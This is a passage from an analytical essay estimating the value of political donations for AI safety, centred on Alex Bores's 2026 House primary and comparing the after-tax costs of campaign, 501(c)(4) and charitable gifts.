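A contribution may do more for access. In the CREDO experiment, describing the visitors as donors produced about one extra meeting with a member or chief of staff for every ten requests. We don't know how this effect depends on the amount given, because the offices weren't told it. A dozen constituents who each give $100 might do as well as one who gives $1,200, and they would have more votes. But federal law forbids trading a contribution for an official act, and donors who get a meeting still need something useful to say.

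Contact from constituents is the most promising of these channels for small sums, at least in the states. Assume that a group can arrange calls for $20 each and that about nine calls raise an undecided legislator's chance of supporting a bill by 5 percentage points. Then $3,500 pays for 175 calls to 20 legislators:

*20 legislators × 0.05 = 1 extra vote*

If every result from 20 votes short to 20 votes over were equally likely, that vote would decide the outcome about 1 time in 40. The real chance is surely much lower, because most bills never reach the floor, leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose, and the bill still needs the other chamber and the governor. But even a chance ten times smaller, 1 in 400, would be about the same as the top of the earlier range for a gift to a primary candidate, 1 in 430. Calls are the better choice only if a single state law is worth about as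 much to the donor as a House seat and the group can find voters who care enough to call.

A single donor can't threaten anyone, because a House member with millions of dollars won't change position over the $3,500 a rival might receive. But 300 people who each pledge that amount can together offer one candidate more than $1 million in hard money. Chamon and Kaplan suspect that membership groups such as AARP and the National Rifle Association are best placed to do this, because their criticism of a politician can prompt many individual contributions.

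Unlike an ordinary gift, a pledge that works leaves donors with their money, which they can then give to a charity. But legislators have to believe the pledge, and they probably won't until the group has carried out a threat or defended an ally at least once. Doing so is expensive and may fail. It can also use up most of the group's reserve, as the Bores race did for Public First.

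## Donors' own estimates for a congressional race

The Bores campaign also prompted an unusually detailed public estimate of how much a contribution helps. On October 20, 2025, the day Bores announced that he was running, Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). Neyman estimated that each $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. At that rate, a $3,500 gift would add 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,400. Neyman put Bores's chance of winning at 20 percent and planned to give $7,000 himself.

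### From $300 a vote to $85,000 a point

New York's 12th district is so Democratic that whoever won the primary would win the seat. An extra vote for Bores could matter only if he would otherwise lose the primary narrowly, so Neyman began by estimating how likely that was. His simplest version treats every winning margin from 0 to 30 points as equally likely, which puts 1 race in 30 within a single point. It gives Bores a two-thirds chance of being one of the top two candidates in such a race, and an even chance of being the one who falls short:

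*1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 in 90*

Neyman also simulated the candidates' vote shares, with averages of 35 percent for Micah Lasher, 25 percent for Bores and 15 percent for Erik Bottcher, a city council member. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45 percent of the simulated elections. Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote, so one point was about 900 votes. Bores's chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was therefore about 1.6 percent.

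He then assumed that $300 of advertising would improve Bores's margin against the front-runner by one vote. A thousand votes would cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 points:

*$300,000 ÷ 1.6 = about $190,000 per percentage point*

Neyman counted money given before the end of 2025 as twice as valuable as later money, because it helps to win endorsements and discourage rivals. He counted launch-day money as 2.5 times as valuable, since campaigns usually announce their first-day total. These multipliers cut the cost of a point to $95,000 and $75,000. An allowance of about 10 percent for provoking the other side brought the final figures to $105,000 and $85,000. (At one point Neyman writes $210,000 where the arithmetic requires $190,000, but the slip doesn't affect the results.)

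The $300 has the weakest basis of these inputs. Neyman started with $100 for an ordinary primary, and he admits that he has no good source for that number. He based it on his own sense of how much campaigns spend and on figures that experts had mentioned casually. He tripled it because he expected the district's wealthy residents to fund the candidates well, and because advertising in New York is expensive. He thought the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The early-money multipliers came from political operatives, who told him that early gifts are worth two to four times as much as later ones. He chose the low end because operatives have a reason to push donors to give early.

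Neyman worked out the opposition allowance in more detail, by imagining that Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day. He thought the tech industry's super PAC was 80 percent likely to enter the race anyway, and that the extra donations would then lead it to spend $300,000 more. He saw a further 5 percent chance that the donations would draw it into a race it would otherwise have ignored, where it would spend about $2 million. He also assumed that a super PAC dollar does a quarter as much as an early donation:

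*(0.80 × $0.3 million + 0.05 × $2 million) ÷ 4 ÷ $1 million = 8.5%*

Neyman's argument for giving $7,000 instead of $3,500 depends even more on the value of early money. The campaign could spend the second $3,500 only on the general election and would refund it if Bores lost the primary. With an 80 percent chance of a refund, its expected cost was $700. But it still added to the launch-day total, and by Neyman's multipliers, the signal from that total makes up 50 to 60 percent of an early gift's value. Per dollar of expected cost, the second $3,500 would therefore do more than twice as much as the first. The argument is correct if the signal is worth that much, but the second $3,500 had no other value.

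### A wider range from the same model

Three weeks later, Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the calculation using ranges instead of single numbers. Dickens considered the model reasonable and left its structure almost unchanged. The new 50 percent interval for the cost of a point was $36,000 to $380,000. Neyman had given $40,000 to $170,000 for launch day, which Dickens converted to $49,000 to $210,000 for the rest of 2025.

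The true value should fall outside a 50 percent interval half the time. If Dickens's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent interval would run from about $7,000 to $2 million.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the cost per vote. Dickens's range for that cost spans a factor of 10, and the range for the whole calculation spans a factor of 11. Dickens spent 15 minutes on the academic literature and found nothing that clearly contradicted $300 per vote. Dickens suggested that another five to ten hours on this input would improve the estimate more than anything else.

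The replication checks the arithmetic well but the inputs only weakly, because Dickens kept most of Neyman's central guesses. These included the 10 percent opposition allowance, which Dickens thought was too low but had no evidence to replace. Dickens also confirmed that about 90,000 people voted in each of the district's 2020, 2022 and 2024 primaries, but found that 45,000 voted in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016. Low turnout would have made each vote considerably more likely to decide the race.

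### Estimates from later in the campaign

Neyman revised his figures in April 2026, two months before the primary, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). He now estimated that $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. As Neyman had expected, a late gift no longer had the early-money bonus. He also multiplied his estimate of a gift's value by about 1.5 because the race had stayed close, and divided it by about 2.5, mostly because Bores and the outside groups were spending more than he had foreseen.

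Smith, the Bores volunteer, estimated that a $3,500 gift would add about 25 votes if made on launch day and 4 if made near the end, and thought that 250 votes would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. The table converts both sets of estimates to the same units. Neyman's launch-day vote estimate includes the early-money bonus and the opposition allowance.

| Estimate | Votes from $3,500 | Votes needed for one point | Cost of one point |
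|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, launch day | 26 | 625 | $85,000 |
| Smith, launch day | 25 | 250 | $35,000 |
| Neyman, April 2026 | 5 | about 420 | about $290,000 |
| Smith, June 2026 | 4 | 250 | $220,000 |

Neyman and Smith almost agree about how many votes a gift buys. Smith writes that 100 people giving the maximum on launch day would have moved the race by about 8 points. If each gave $7,000, which is how Smith counts a maximum gift elsewhere in the essay, a point would cost about $88,000, almost exactly Neyman's figure. Neyman and Smith differ on how much a vote matters, but for launch-day gifts most of that difference comes from hindsight. Smith's figure of 250 votes is based on how the race looked in June, and a donor in October couldn't have known that it would be close.

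By June, a supporter in New York could often win as many votes by canvassing for a weekend as by donating $3,500. Smith estimates that a good canvasser wins a third of a vote an hour, so 12 hours of canvassing would win four votes, the same as a late donation of that size. Neyman estimated only one vote for every 5 to 10 hours, and recommended canvassing over donating only to people who value their time at less than $100 an hour. Nobody measured either rate. When Smith's essay first appeared on LessWrong as *Gears for political races*, a reader asked how Smith had calculated the canvassing figure. The essay explains it as a count of good conversations, reduced to allow for polite voters and overoptimistic volunteers.

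### Testing the inputs

Neyman's $300 estimate was reasonable for October. It is twice the $150 assumed earlier for an ordinary primary and within the $250 to $460 range for a close House race. But after outside groups spent about $27 million, the price was probably closer to the earlier estimate of at least $800. Neyman's figure had risen to $700 by April. Launch-day donors faced the higher price too, because a campaign that receives $3,500 in October spends most of it the following spring, when the same voters are seeing everyone else's ads.

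Neyman's 1.6 percent chance of a narrow loss implies that one more vote had a 1 in 62,500 chance of deciding the race, which looks about right for a primary eight months away. Smith's equivalent figure is 1 in 25,000, which would be right in June if Bores and Lasher were level and forecasts of the margin were typically off by about 10 points. The chance could also have been lower, because five candidates ended up in the race. If Bores had been only 40 percent likely to finish in the top two, Neyman's simple model would give 1 in 135,000. Neyman expected more candidates to make little difference, because a crowded field also brings the leaders closer together.

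The research on primaries gives little support for any particular early-money multiplier. In *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, a forum discussion of Flynn's 2022 defeat in Oregon, one participant cites Bonica's work as a reason to expect money to help candidates in open primaries. Flynn lost heavily despite some $13 million in support. His loss isn't a fair test of Neyman's claim, because one billionaire supplied most of the money and party leaders couldn't infer from it how many people supported Flynn. Bores's launch-day money came from individual donors, but the retiring congressman and the governor still backed Lasher. Lasher had worked for both of them, so their endorsements are weak evidence of how early money can influence leaders who have no favorite.

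Neyman's 10 percent discount for opposition covers only the extra opposition a donation would provoke, so the $8 million that Leading the Future spent doesn't show that the discount was too low. The network would probably have spent most of that money whatever Bores raised. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the network described its campaign as payback for his work on New York's AI law. If every donated dollar provoked two dollars of attacks, Neyman's method would give a discount of 50 percent, and four dollars of attacks would cancel the donation's benefit completely. Neyman came to believe that the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favorable press coverage, in which case provoking them would have been a benefit.

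His larger mistake was about how total spending would affect the cost of a vote. He expected the industry to spend millions, but he didn't foresee that Bores's allies would respond by spending more than twice as much. By April, spending by both sides had made each vote more expensive, which reduced the value of a gift far more than any opposition the gift itself provoked.

The next table recalculates the cost of a point for a launch-day gift. The middle column uses Neyman's revised price of $700 a vote and a smaller early-money bonus than his. The unfavorable price of $1,600 doubles the $800 average to allow for diminishing returns. The last column shows how the result changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their middle values.

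| Input | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable | Cost of a point if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per vote of margin | $300 | $700 | $1,600 | $140,000 to $740,000 |
| Chance that one vote decides | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 62,500 | 1 in 135,000 | $130,000 to $700,000 |
| Early-money multiplier | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | $190,000 to $490,000 |
| Opposition discount | 0% | 10% | 50% | $290,000 to $580,000 |
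| **Cost of one point** | **$30,000** | **$320,000** | **$4.3 million** | |
| **Effect of $3,500** | **1 in 860** | **1 in 9,300** | **1 in 120,000** | |

The outer columns are extreme cases, since all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. In the middle column, a point costs almost four times Neyman's figure, but less than the top of Dickens's range. The chance that one vote decides the race matters about as much here as the cost per vote. Dickens found the cost per vote far more important, mainly because Dickens didn't seriously question how close the race would be in that replication.

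The middle estimate is also less than half the earlier figure of 1 in 4,300 for a gift to a typical close general election. Primaries may usually be better targets than general elections, but this one was in Manhattan and attracted $27 million.

### One in five thousand

The electoral calculation covers only half of the return. The other half is what a win would have been worth, and Neyman's answer was that having Bores in Congress would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by about 1 in 5,000. He multiplied four guesses:

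*5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 1 in 5,000*

The 5 percent is how much higher Neyman thinks existential risk would be if the US government generally made unwise decisions about AI instead of wise ones. The 10 percent is Congress's share of the government's influence, most of which he assigns to the executive branch. The 2 percent is how much better he thinks Bores would make Congress on AI, and the final 2 doubles the result to account for the good Bores might do in higher office.

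The first guess can't be tested with data. A donor who thinks the total existential risk from AI is 1 percent can't accept it, because it assumes better government can reduce the risk by more than that.

The 2 percent figure is easier to examine. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of its influence is about 0.2 percent. Neyman assumed that Bores would have ten times that on AI. Some of this advantage is plausible. Most members have few staff and many subjects to cover, so a member who knows one subject well can have more influence on it, and Neyman thought Bores might be the only member to make AI safety the top priority. Neyman suggested that Bores might, for example, add safety provisions to larger AI bills and sponsor a major law once it was politically feasible.

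Neyman also thought Bores might get $1 billion for AI safety into a federal budget, and he put the expected gain in technical research funding at around $50 million a year. This seems optimistic for a new member. In the study of university earmarks, lobbying paid off only for universities whose legislator sat on an appropriations committee, and new members rarely get those seats.

Neyman based the doubling on a 4 percent chance that Bores becomes a senator, 4 percent that he joins the cabinet, 2 percent that he becomes governor and 0.2 percent that he becomes president. These chances add up to about 10 percent, so if the offices account for half of Bores's expected impact, reaching one of them must be worth about ten times as much as serving in the House. That could be true of a commerce secretary who oversees AI policy. But reaching such a position usually takes years, so this route adds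 little for a donor who expects the crucial decisions about AI to come soon.

The calculation also leaves out Bores's opponent, Lasher. As Politico notes, Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centers. Cosponsoring a bill takes much less commitment than writing one and getting it passed, so Bores may well have been more useful. But if Lasher would do half as much good in Congress, electing Bores instead was worth 1 in 10,000.

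Modest changes to the guesses can together make the estimate much smaller. Replacing 5 percent with 1 percent and 2 percent with 0.5 percent, and dropping the doubling, gives 1 in 200,000, which is 40 times smaller.

How much this matters depends on what else the donor might fund. If an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, reducing its probability by 1 in 5,000 would save 1.6 million lives on average. At Neyman's $85,000 a point, the equivalent of a whole win costs $8.5 million, so a win that achieved this reduction would save lives for about $5 each. The table repeats this calculation for the three costs from the sensitivity analysis.

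| Cost of one point | Cost per life if a win is worth 1 in 5,000 | Cost per life if a win is worth 1 in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $2 | $75 |
| $320,000 | $20 | $800 |
| $4.3 million | $270 | $11,000 |

Anyone who accepts the 1 in 5,000 figure will prefer the Bores campaign to almost any charity outside AI safety, even with the most pessimistic electoral estimate. Estimates of the cost of a vote hardly affect that comparison, because the conclusion comes from multiplying a small probability that nobody can check by the world's population.

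The comparison with other AI safety projects is much closer, because the same multiplication raises their value too. Neyman guessed that $8.5 million could instead start about ten people on careers in AI policy, and that having Bores in Congress would be substantially better, though perhaps less than ten times better. At the middle estimate of $320,000 a point, the same expected gain costs $32 million, enough for nearly 40 careers. If having Bores in Congress were worth 30 such careers, the launch-day estimate would favor the campaign and the middle estimate would favor the careers.

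Donating would also hurt some donors' career prospects. Campaign contributions are public, and Neyman believed that the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants who had given to Democrats. By his estimate, a technical researcher who had never given to Democrats should donate if *p × r* is below 2 percent, where *p* is the chance of wanting a federal job and *r* is the value of having that researcher in government as a fraction of the value of having Bores in Congress. For a researcher with a *p* of 10 percent and an *r* of 3 percent, the product is 0.3 percent, well below the limit. With the middle estimate of the cost of a point, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent, much closer to that researcher's 0.3 percent. For policy researchers, Neyman set the limit at half the technical one and expected *p* to be much higher, so many of them would do more good by not giving.

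### Learning from a loss

Bores's loss, by about 4 points, is almost no evidence about Neyman's estimate. Suppose that donors gave $850,000 because of Neyman's post, and that Bores would have had a 10 percent chance of winning without that money. If Neyman was right, the money raised that chance to 20 percent, so Bores would still lose 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if the money did nothing. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the primary should now put the chance that the money did nothing at 53 percent.

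A win would have been stronger evidence, since it was twice as likely if Neyman was right, but it would still have left a one-in-three chance that the money did nothing. Many donors would surely have taken a win as proof that their money worked. Smith predicted before the vote that donors would feel short-changed if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, and pointed out that their gifts would have mattered just as little if he won comfortably.

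Flynn's supporters had the same argument in 2022. In *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, one commenter objected to drawing lessons from a single, highly uncertain result. The commenter also recalled that some people who worked with political data had considered Flynn a good investment early on but not later. Two losses are a little more informative than one, but two candidates who each had a 1 in 4 chance of winning would both lose 56 percent of the time.

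Donors can learn more from the details of a race than from who won it. *Coming around to political donations* describes deciding, after Flynn's defeat, to check early whether voters were responding to a candidate and to look for someone who had already won a local election. It also describes giving to Bores, who passed that test, after reading Neyman's analysis. Bores then won 35 percent of the vote, ten points more than Neyman had guessed in October. This suggests that the campaign won votes more effectively than expected, though it can't show whether hard money, the super PACs or the publicity from being attacked was responsible.

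Testing the model properly would take many races. Donors could publish their estimates of vote share, turnout and outside spending before each vote, then compare them with the results. After 30 primaries they would know whether they tend to underestimate outside spending, as Neyman did here. They would still need a field experiment to measure the cost of a vote.

Accounts published since the primary have focused more on the value of a win than on the cost of each vote. In April, Neyman had raised his estimate of that value, partly because he had heard that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid supporting AI safety for fear of Leading the Future. He thought a Bores victory would make the network look weak. Politico reported a similar effect even though Bores lost, and a person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale.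 Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory." In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the backlash to the attacks had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning.

Carson and Calvin both have an interest in making the loss look good. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry group, told Politico that people only need to spin when they haven't succeeded. The anonymous source is better evidence, because a network that thought its attacks had worked would have good reason to threaten more.

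Bores also kept some influence. In September he was pressing the Democratic Party to agree on an AI policy, and he told Fortune that even the questions people ask about AI were still open (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*).

Neyman's calculation assigns no value to a loss. If a close loss brought a fifth of the benefits of a win, moving Bores from losing to winning was worth a fifth less than Neyman thought. But the donations may have helped make the loss close, and the model omits that effect.

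## Political gifts compared with deductible gifts

Neyman compared electing Bores with starting ten people on AI policy careers dollar for dollar, but for many donors the after-tax cost of giving a dollar to each is different. Donors who itemize deductions, or list them individually on a tax return, can subtract charitable gifts from their taxable income. No donor can deduct a gift to a candidate, a super PAC or a 501(c)(4).

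Suppose the deduction is worth 35 percent. Each dollar given to a charity lowers the donor's tax bill by 35 cents, so its after-tax price is 65 cents, while a political dollar costs a full dollar. The income that pays for $1.00 of political giving therefore pays for:

*$1.00 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $1.54 of charity*

At this ratio, a political dollar has to do 1.54 times as much good as a charitable dollar to break even. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, since estimates of the cost of a percentage point for Bores ran from $30,000 to $4.3 million. But the break-even ratio is 1 for some donors and much higher than 1.54 for others.

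### The deduction in 2026

The 35 percent figure applies to people with very high incomes. The top income tax rate is 37 percent, but new rules described by the IRS reduce itemized deductions by up to 5.4 percent once taxable income passes $640,600, or $768,700 for a married couple filing jointly. Multiplying 37 percent by the remaining 94.6 percent gives 35 percent. In an example from Fidelity, an investment firm, a $1,000 gift now saves a top-bracket donor $350 instead of $370. An itemizer in the 24 percent bracket can give $1.32 to charity for the same after-tax cost as a $1 political gift.

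Itemizing makes sense only for people whose deductions exceed the standard deduction, which is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a couple. In 2025, people who didn't itemize could deduct nothing for gifts to charity. Starting in 2026, they can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. The University of Florida's extension service calculates in *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions* (2026) that this saves a couple in the 22 percent bracket at most $440. For that couple, $1.00 of political giving costs as much as $1.28 of charity until they reach the $2,000 limit, after which the two cost the same.

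Donors who itemize can now deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of adjusted gross income, which is roughly income before most deductions. A donor with an adjusted gross income of $700,000 gets no deduction for the first $3,500 given in a year, but after giving $10,000 can deduct all of the next $3,500. This floor matters mainly to people who give away a small share of their income, and they can reduce its effect by making several years' gifts in one year.

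### Giving shares instead of cash

The gap is wider for a donor whose shares have risen in value. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* that selling the shares triggers capital gains tax, but giving them directly to a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4) does not. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) also describes a gift of shares to a 501(c)(4) as generally free of capital gains tax for the donor. A donor who gives shares to a campaign owes the same tax as if they had sold the shares and given the cash.

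Donors who give shares to a charity after holding them for more than a year can also deduct the full market value, including the gain they never paid tax on. Kaufman finds this rule bizarre but recommends using it.

Take shares that originally cost the donor nothing, and a 23.8 percent tax on the gain, made up of the top federal rate of 20 percent and a 3.8 percent tax on investment income. Selling $1.31 of shares leaves $1.00 for a campaign. The donor could instead hand the same shares to a 501(c)(4), which would get the whole $1.31. For a charity, each dollar of shares costs the donor the 76.2 cents that a sale would have left, minus a 35-cent tax saving. The net price is 41.2 cents, so the same sacrifice provides:

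*$1.00 ÷ (1 − 0.238 − 0.35) = $2.43*

A dollar to a campaign therefore has to do 2.43 times as much good as a dollar to a charity, and a dollar to a 501(c)(4) has to do 1.85 times as much.

The $1.31 is less certain than the other two figures. The 501(c)(4) takes on the donor's original purchase price for tax purposes, and it may owe tax if it sells the shares at a gain and spends money on elections in the same year. That tax could cancel most or all of the advantage, so a donor should ask the group about its plans before transferring the shares.

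State taxes can raise the ratio further. Kaufman uses a 9.3 percent California tax rate for a couple in San Francisco. If a state both taxed the gain and allowed a deduction at that rate, the charity would get more than $4 for every dollar a campaign got.

An employer may also match gifts to charities, and a one-for-one match doubles the amount the charity receives. Matching can be expensive for a company with many newly rich employees. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic disclosed a large non-cash charity expense to prospective investors before it went public.

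The table shows how much several donors could give for the same $1.00 of spendable income. It assumes itemizers have already passed the floor, and it leaves out state taxes.

| Donor and gift | Campaign | 501(c)(4) | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction, allowance used up | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Standard deduction, 22% bracket, within the allowance | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.28 |
| Itemizer, 24% bracket, cash | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.32 |
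| Top bracket, cash | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.54 |
| Top bracket, cash, employer match | $1.00 | $1.00 | $3.08 |
| Top bracket, shares that have doubled in price | $1.00 | $1.14 | $1.88 |
| Top bracket, shares that cost nothing | $1.00 | $1.31 | $2.43 |
| Top bracket, shares that cost nothing, employer match | $1.00 | $1.31 | $4.85 |

The rows with a match are upper limits, because they count the employer's money as if it would otherwise have done nothing useful. An employee who would reach the program's annual limit anyway gets no extra match for the next gift. Matches from foundations need even more skepticism, because a foundation that funds AI safety would probably have spent much of the money on it anyway. One such funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, matched 2025 gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) up to $1.3 million.

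### Why political money may be scarce

The main argument for making political gifts despite their higher after-tax cost is that few other funders can. Charities, including private foundations, may not support candidates. The same rule covers donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let a donor take the deduction now and recommend grants later. Foundations can support the nonpartisan work of a 501(c)(4), but the restrictions deter many of them.

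In a discussion of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), a reader asked whether advocacy groups had to be 50 percent more effective than charities to make up for the lost deduction. Eevee replied that this wasn't necessarily the point, because a large foundation can fill a gap in a charity's budget much more easily than one in an advocacy group's, so an individual's money is more likely to make a difference at the advocacy group. Eevee added that the deduction is irrelevant to the many people who don't itemize.

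Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in AI safety, has made large grants to charities, including about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and about $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in the field. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since a grant can cover several years and a lobbying report covers only part of what an advocacy group does. But each grant is roughly a hundred times the lobbying figure, so a large gap would probably remain after adjusting for these differences.

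Hard money stays somewhat scarce because the law limits each donor to $3,500 per candidate per election. A candidate who wants to raise $1 million this way needs hundreds of donors, however rich they are. According to *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a post by Michael Dickens, someone at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that this is why the best opportunities depend on small donors. The group may be well funded, but its PAC still needs many donors.

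A donor with $3,500 is choosing where to put the next $3,500, and for that choice it doesn't matter that the total given in hard money is small. A reader of Transformer's article on hard money objected that AI company employees had given $880,000 while super PACs had spent $25 million, so hard money would have to be roughly 20 times as efficient to have the same influence. That is a good reason not to expect hard money to outweigh super PAC spending overall, but it isn't a reason to give the $3,500 elsewhere.

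A group may also be short of money because its work doesn't help, so scarcity doesn't prove that the next dollar is valuable. Diminishing returns are the best general reason to expect more from a small field. In Kang's model of energy lobbying, an extra dollar added to a $300,000 effort buys about five times as much support as one added to a $3 million effort. That would easily make up for the factor of 1.54 if AI lobbying works the same way and the smaller group is equally competent.

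### Large donors on the political side

The gap has narrowed since donors first pointed it out. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, 65 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First network.

The groups on Eevee's list already had very different needs in October 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large foundation grants for both its charity and its 501(c)(4), which shows that the legal barriers aren't absolute. The Future of Life Institute was relying on a very large gift from the crypto founder Vitalik Buterin. The AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were looking for money, although Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, replied that the AI Policy Network by then had enough for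 most of 2026. This information is more than a year old, and whether advocacy groups need money has to be checked for each group.

Anthropic's stock market debut could again change how much money AI safety charities have. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many nonprofits hope to direct this money to global health or animal welfare. But if AI safety charities got just 1 percent of the founders' pledge, that would be $1.1 billion, enough for about 30 grants the size of Redwood's.

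A large increase in charitable money would make an individual's deductible gift less valuable and strengthen the case for political giving. But newly rich employees can also give shares directly to a 501(c)(4), so advocacy groups may soon be well funded too. Hard money would be the last of the three to become well funded, because the cap limits each new millionaire to the same $3,500 as any other donor.

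### Charities that lobby

A charity can lobby as well as do research. If it makes the 501(h) election, the numerical test introduced at the start, it knows exactly how much it may spend on lobbying. It makes the election by filing a short form with the IRS, and the election lasts until the charity revokes it. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, so one that overspends by $40,000 owes $10,000. It may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period.

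Charities can do more policy work than the lobbying limits suggest, because lobbying is defined narrowly. For a charity that has made the 501(h) election, direct lobbying means communicating with a legislator and expressing a view about specific legislation, according to Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021). Explaining AI risk to a Senate office without taking a position on a bill doesn't count as lobbying. Asking the public to contact legislators about a bill counts as grassroots lobbying, which has a separate, lower limit.

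A charity with a $3.2 million budget could legally spend $310,000 a year on lobbying, as much as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent. Charitable status hardly constrains a group at that scale. It does constrain a group that wants to spend several million dollars a year on lobbying, because a charity's limit never rises above $1 million, and any group that wants to influence elections.

PauseAI US, for example, is a charity that organizes protests calling for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI and employs a full-time lobbyist. In May 2025 it ran a letter-writing campaign against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. A donor who believes in advocacy can therefore fund it and still take the deduction, as long as the charity has not reached its lobbying limits. The break-even of 1.54 applies to work that only a political recipient can do, such as electing a candidate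 or lobbying on a larger scale than any charity may.

### Capacity that outlasts an election

Most of the value of campaign spending is gone after the vote. The effect of Rick Perry's television ads in Texas disappeared within a week. A losing campaign leaves behind little more than a donor list and some experienced volunteers. A training program can produce people who work on AI policy for decades, and useful research stays available to whoever writes the next bill. If a person's work has the same value every year, a 20-year career is worth ten times as much as a two-year House term.

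That advantage shrinks if the crucial decisions about AI come soon. A donor who expects them within three years would count only three years of the career, some of them spent learning the job. A House member elected now can vote on bills in January. Incumbents also usually win again, so a successful campaign can lead to more than one term.

### Polarization

Political giving could also make AI safety a partisan issue. Bores and Scott Wiener, the two congressional candidates Dickens considered, are both Democrats. Dickens worried that they might create polarization, make AI safety look bad or prove poor advocates, and left all three questions open.

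Even a small amount of polarization could be expensive. Suppose donors spend $1 million and raise a Democrat's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, which is about the middle estimate for the Bores race. Suppose also that having this person in Congress would raise the chance of a good AI safety law by 1 point. The expected gain is:

*0.03 × 1 point = 0.03 points*

The gain disappears if the same spending makes Republicans slightly more likely to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and this lowers the law's chance of passing by 0.03 percentage points. No poll or study could detect a change that small, so the evidence can't rule it out.

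Political gifts could also help keep AI safety bipartisan. Public First spent money supporting two Republicans in the primaries, Pete Ricketts and Rhett Marques, and a Republican who owes something to safety donors may do more to keep the issue bipartisan than another Democrat would. The related risk that spending provokes opposition is better documented, since spending on each side of the Bores race drew more spending from the other.

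Charitable work can backfire too. Dickens believes that MIRI's warnings about AI helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, which in Dickens's view greatly increased the danger. Dickens doesn't blame MIRI, because nobody could have predicted this. But a donor who lowers the estimated value of a political gift to account for backlash should do the same for a charitable gift.

### How some donors decided

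In late 2025, Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. Dickens thinks that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research, that somebody should be organizing protests and letter-writing campaigns, and that no grantmaker was supporting this group. Tax rules had a smaller influence on the choice. Most of Dickens's charitable money was already in a donor-advised fund, which can't pay for political work, so deductible and political gifts came from separate pools of money.

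Dickens began thinking seriously about political gifts only in late September, and by late October still had too many unanswered questions to recommend any. Dickens tentatively favored ControlAI, a 501(c)(4) that advocates for a pause in AI development, because it was open about what it does and focused on extinction risk. Dickens also complained that most information about political groups' effectiveness comes from the groups themselves.

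Kaufman, who gave to Flynn in 2022 and later to Bores and several others, has moved further toward politics and now thinks political donations should be the main form of giving. Most charitable dollars, including much of the money Anthropic employees have put into donor-advised funds, can never go to a candidate, but an individual can give to one from ordinary taxable income. Kaufman finds the shift a bit depressing because it means moving even further from helping the world's poorest people directly.

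Stein-Perlman made the strongest claim. In a reply to Eevee's post, he wrote that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed five times as impactful as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, and offered to advise people with at least $20,000 to give. If he is right, and a dollar to the best 501(c)(4) does as much good as a dollar to the best charity, these gifts would clear every break-even in the table, the highest of which is 4.85. But he gave no calculation and didn't name the opportunities publicly. Neyman's estimate for Bores was far more transparent, and the middle estimate in the previous section still came out almost four times as expensive. An error of that size would cut a factor of five to about 1.3, which is below break-even for an itemizing donor in the top bracket.

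### Evidence on the next dollar to a charity

A donor who questions the cost of a vote should be equally demanding about what a charity would do with another $3,500. The calculation has the same form as the one for lobbying:

*Value of the gift = extra work the dollars pay for × change in risk for each unit of work × value of that change*

The first term is easy to overestimate. If a charity has a large funder that covers whatever its budget still needs, a $3,500 gift lets the funder give $3,500 less, and the gift in effect goes to the funder's next-best project. This is why Dickens cares whether grantmakers support a group, and why a well-run charity with a $36 million grant can be a poor place for a small gift.

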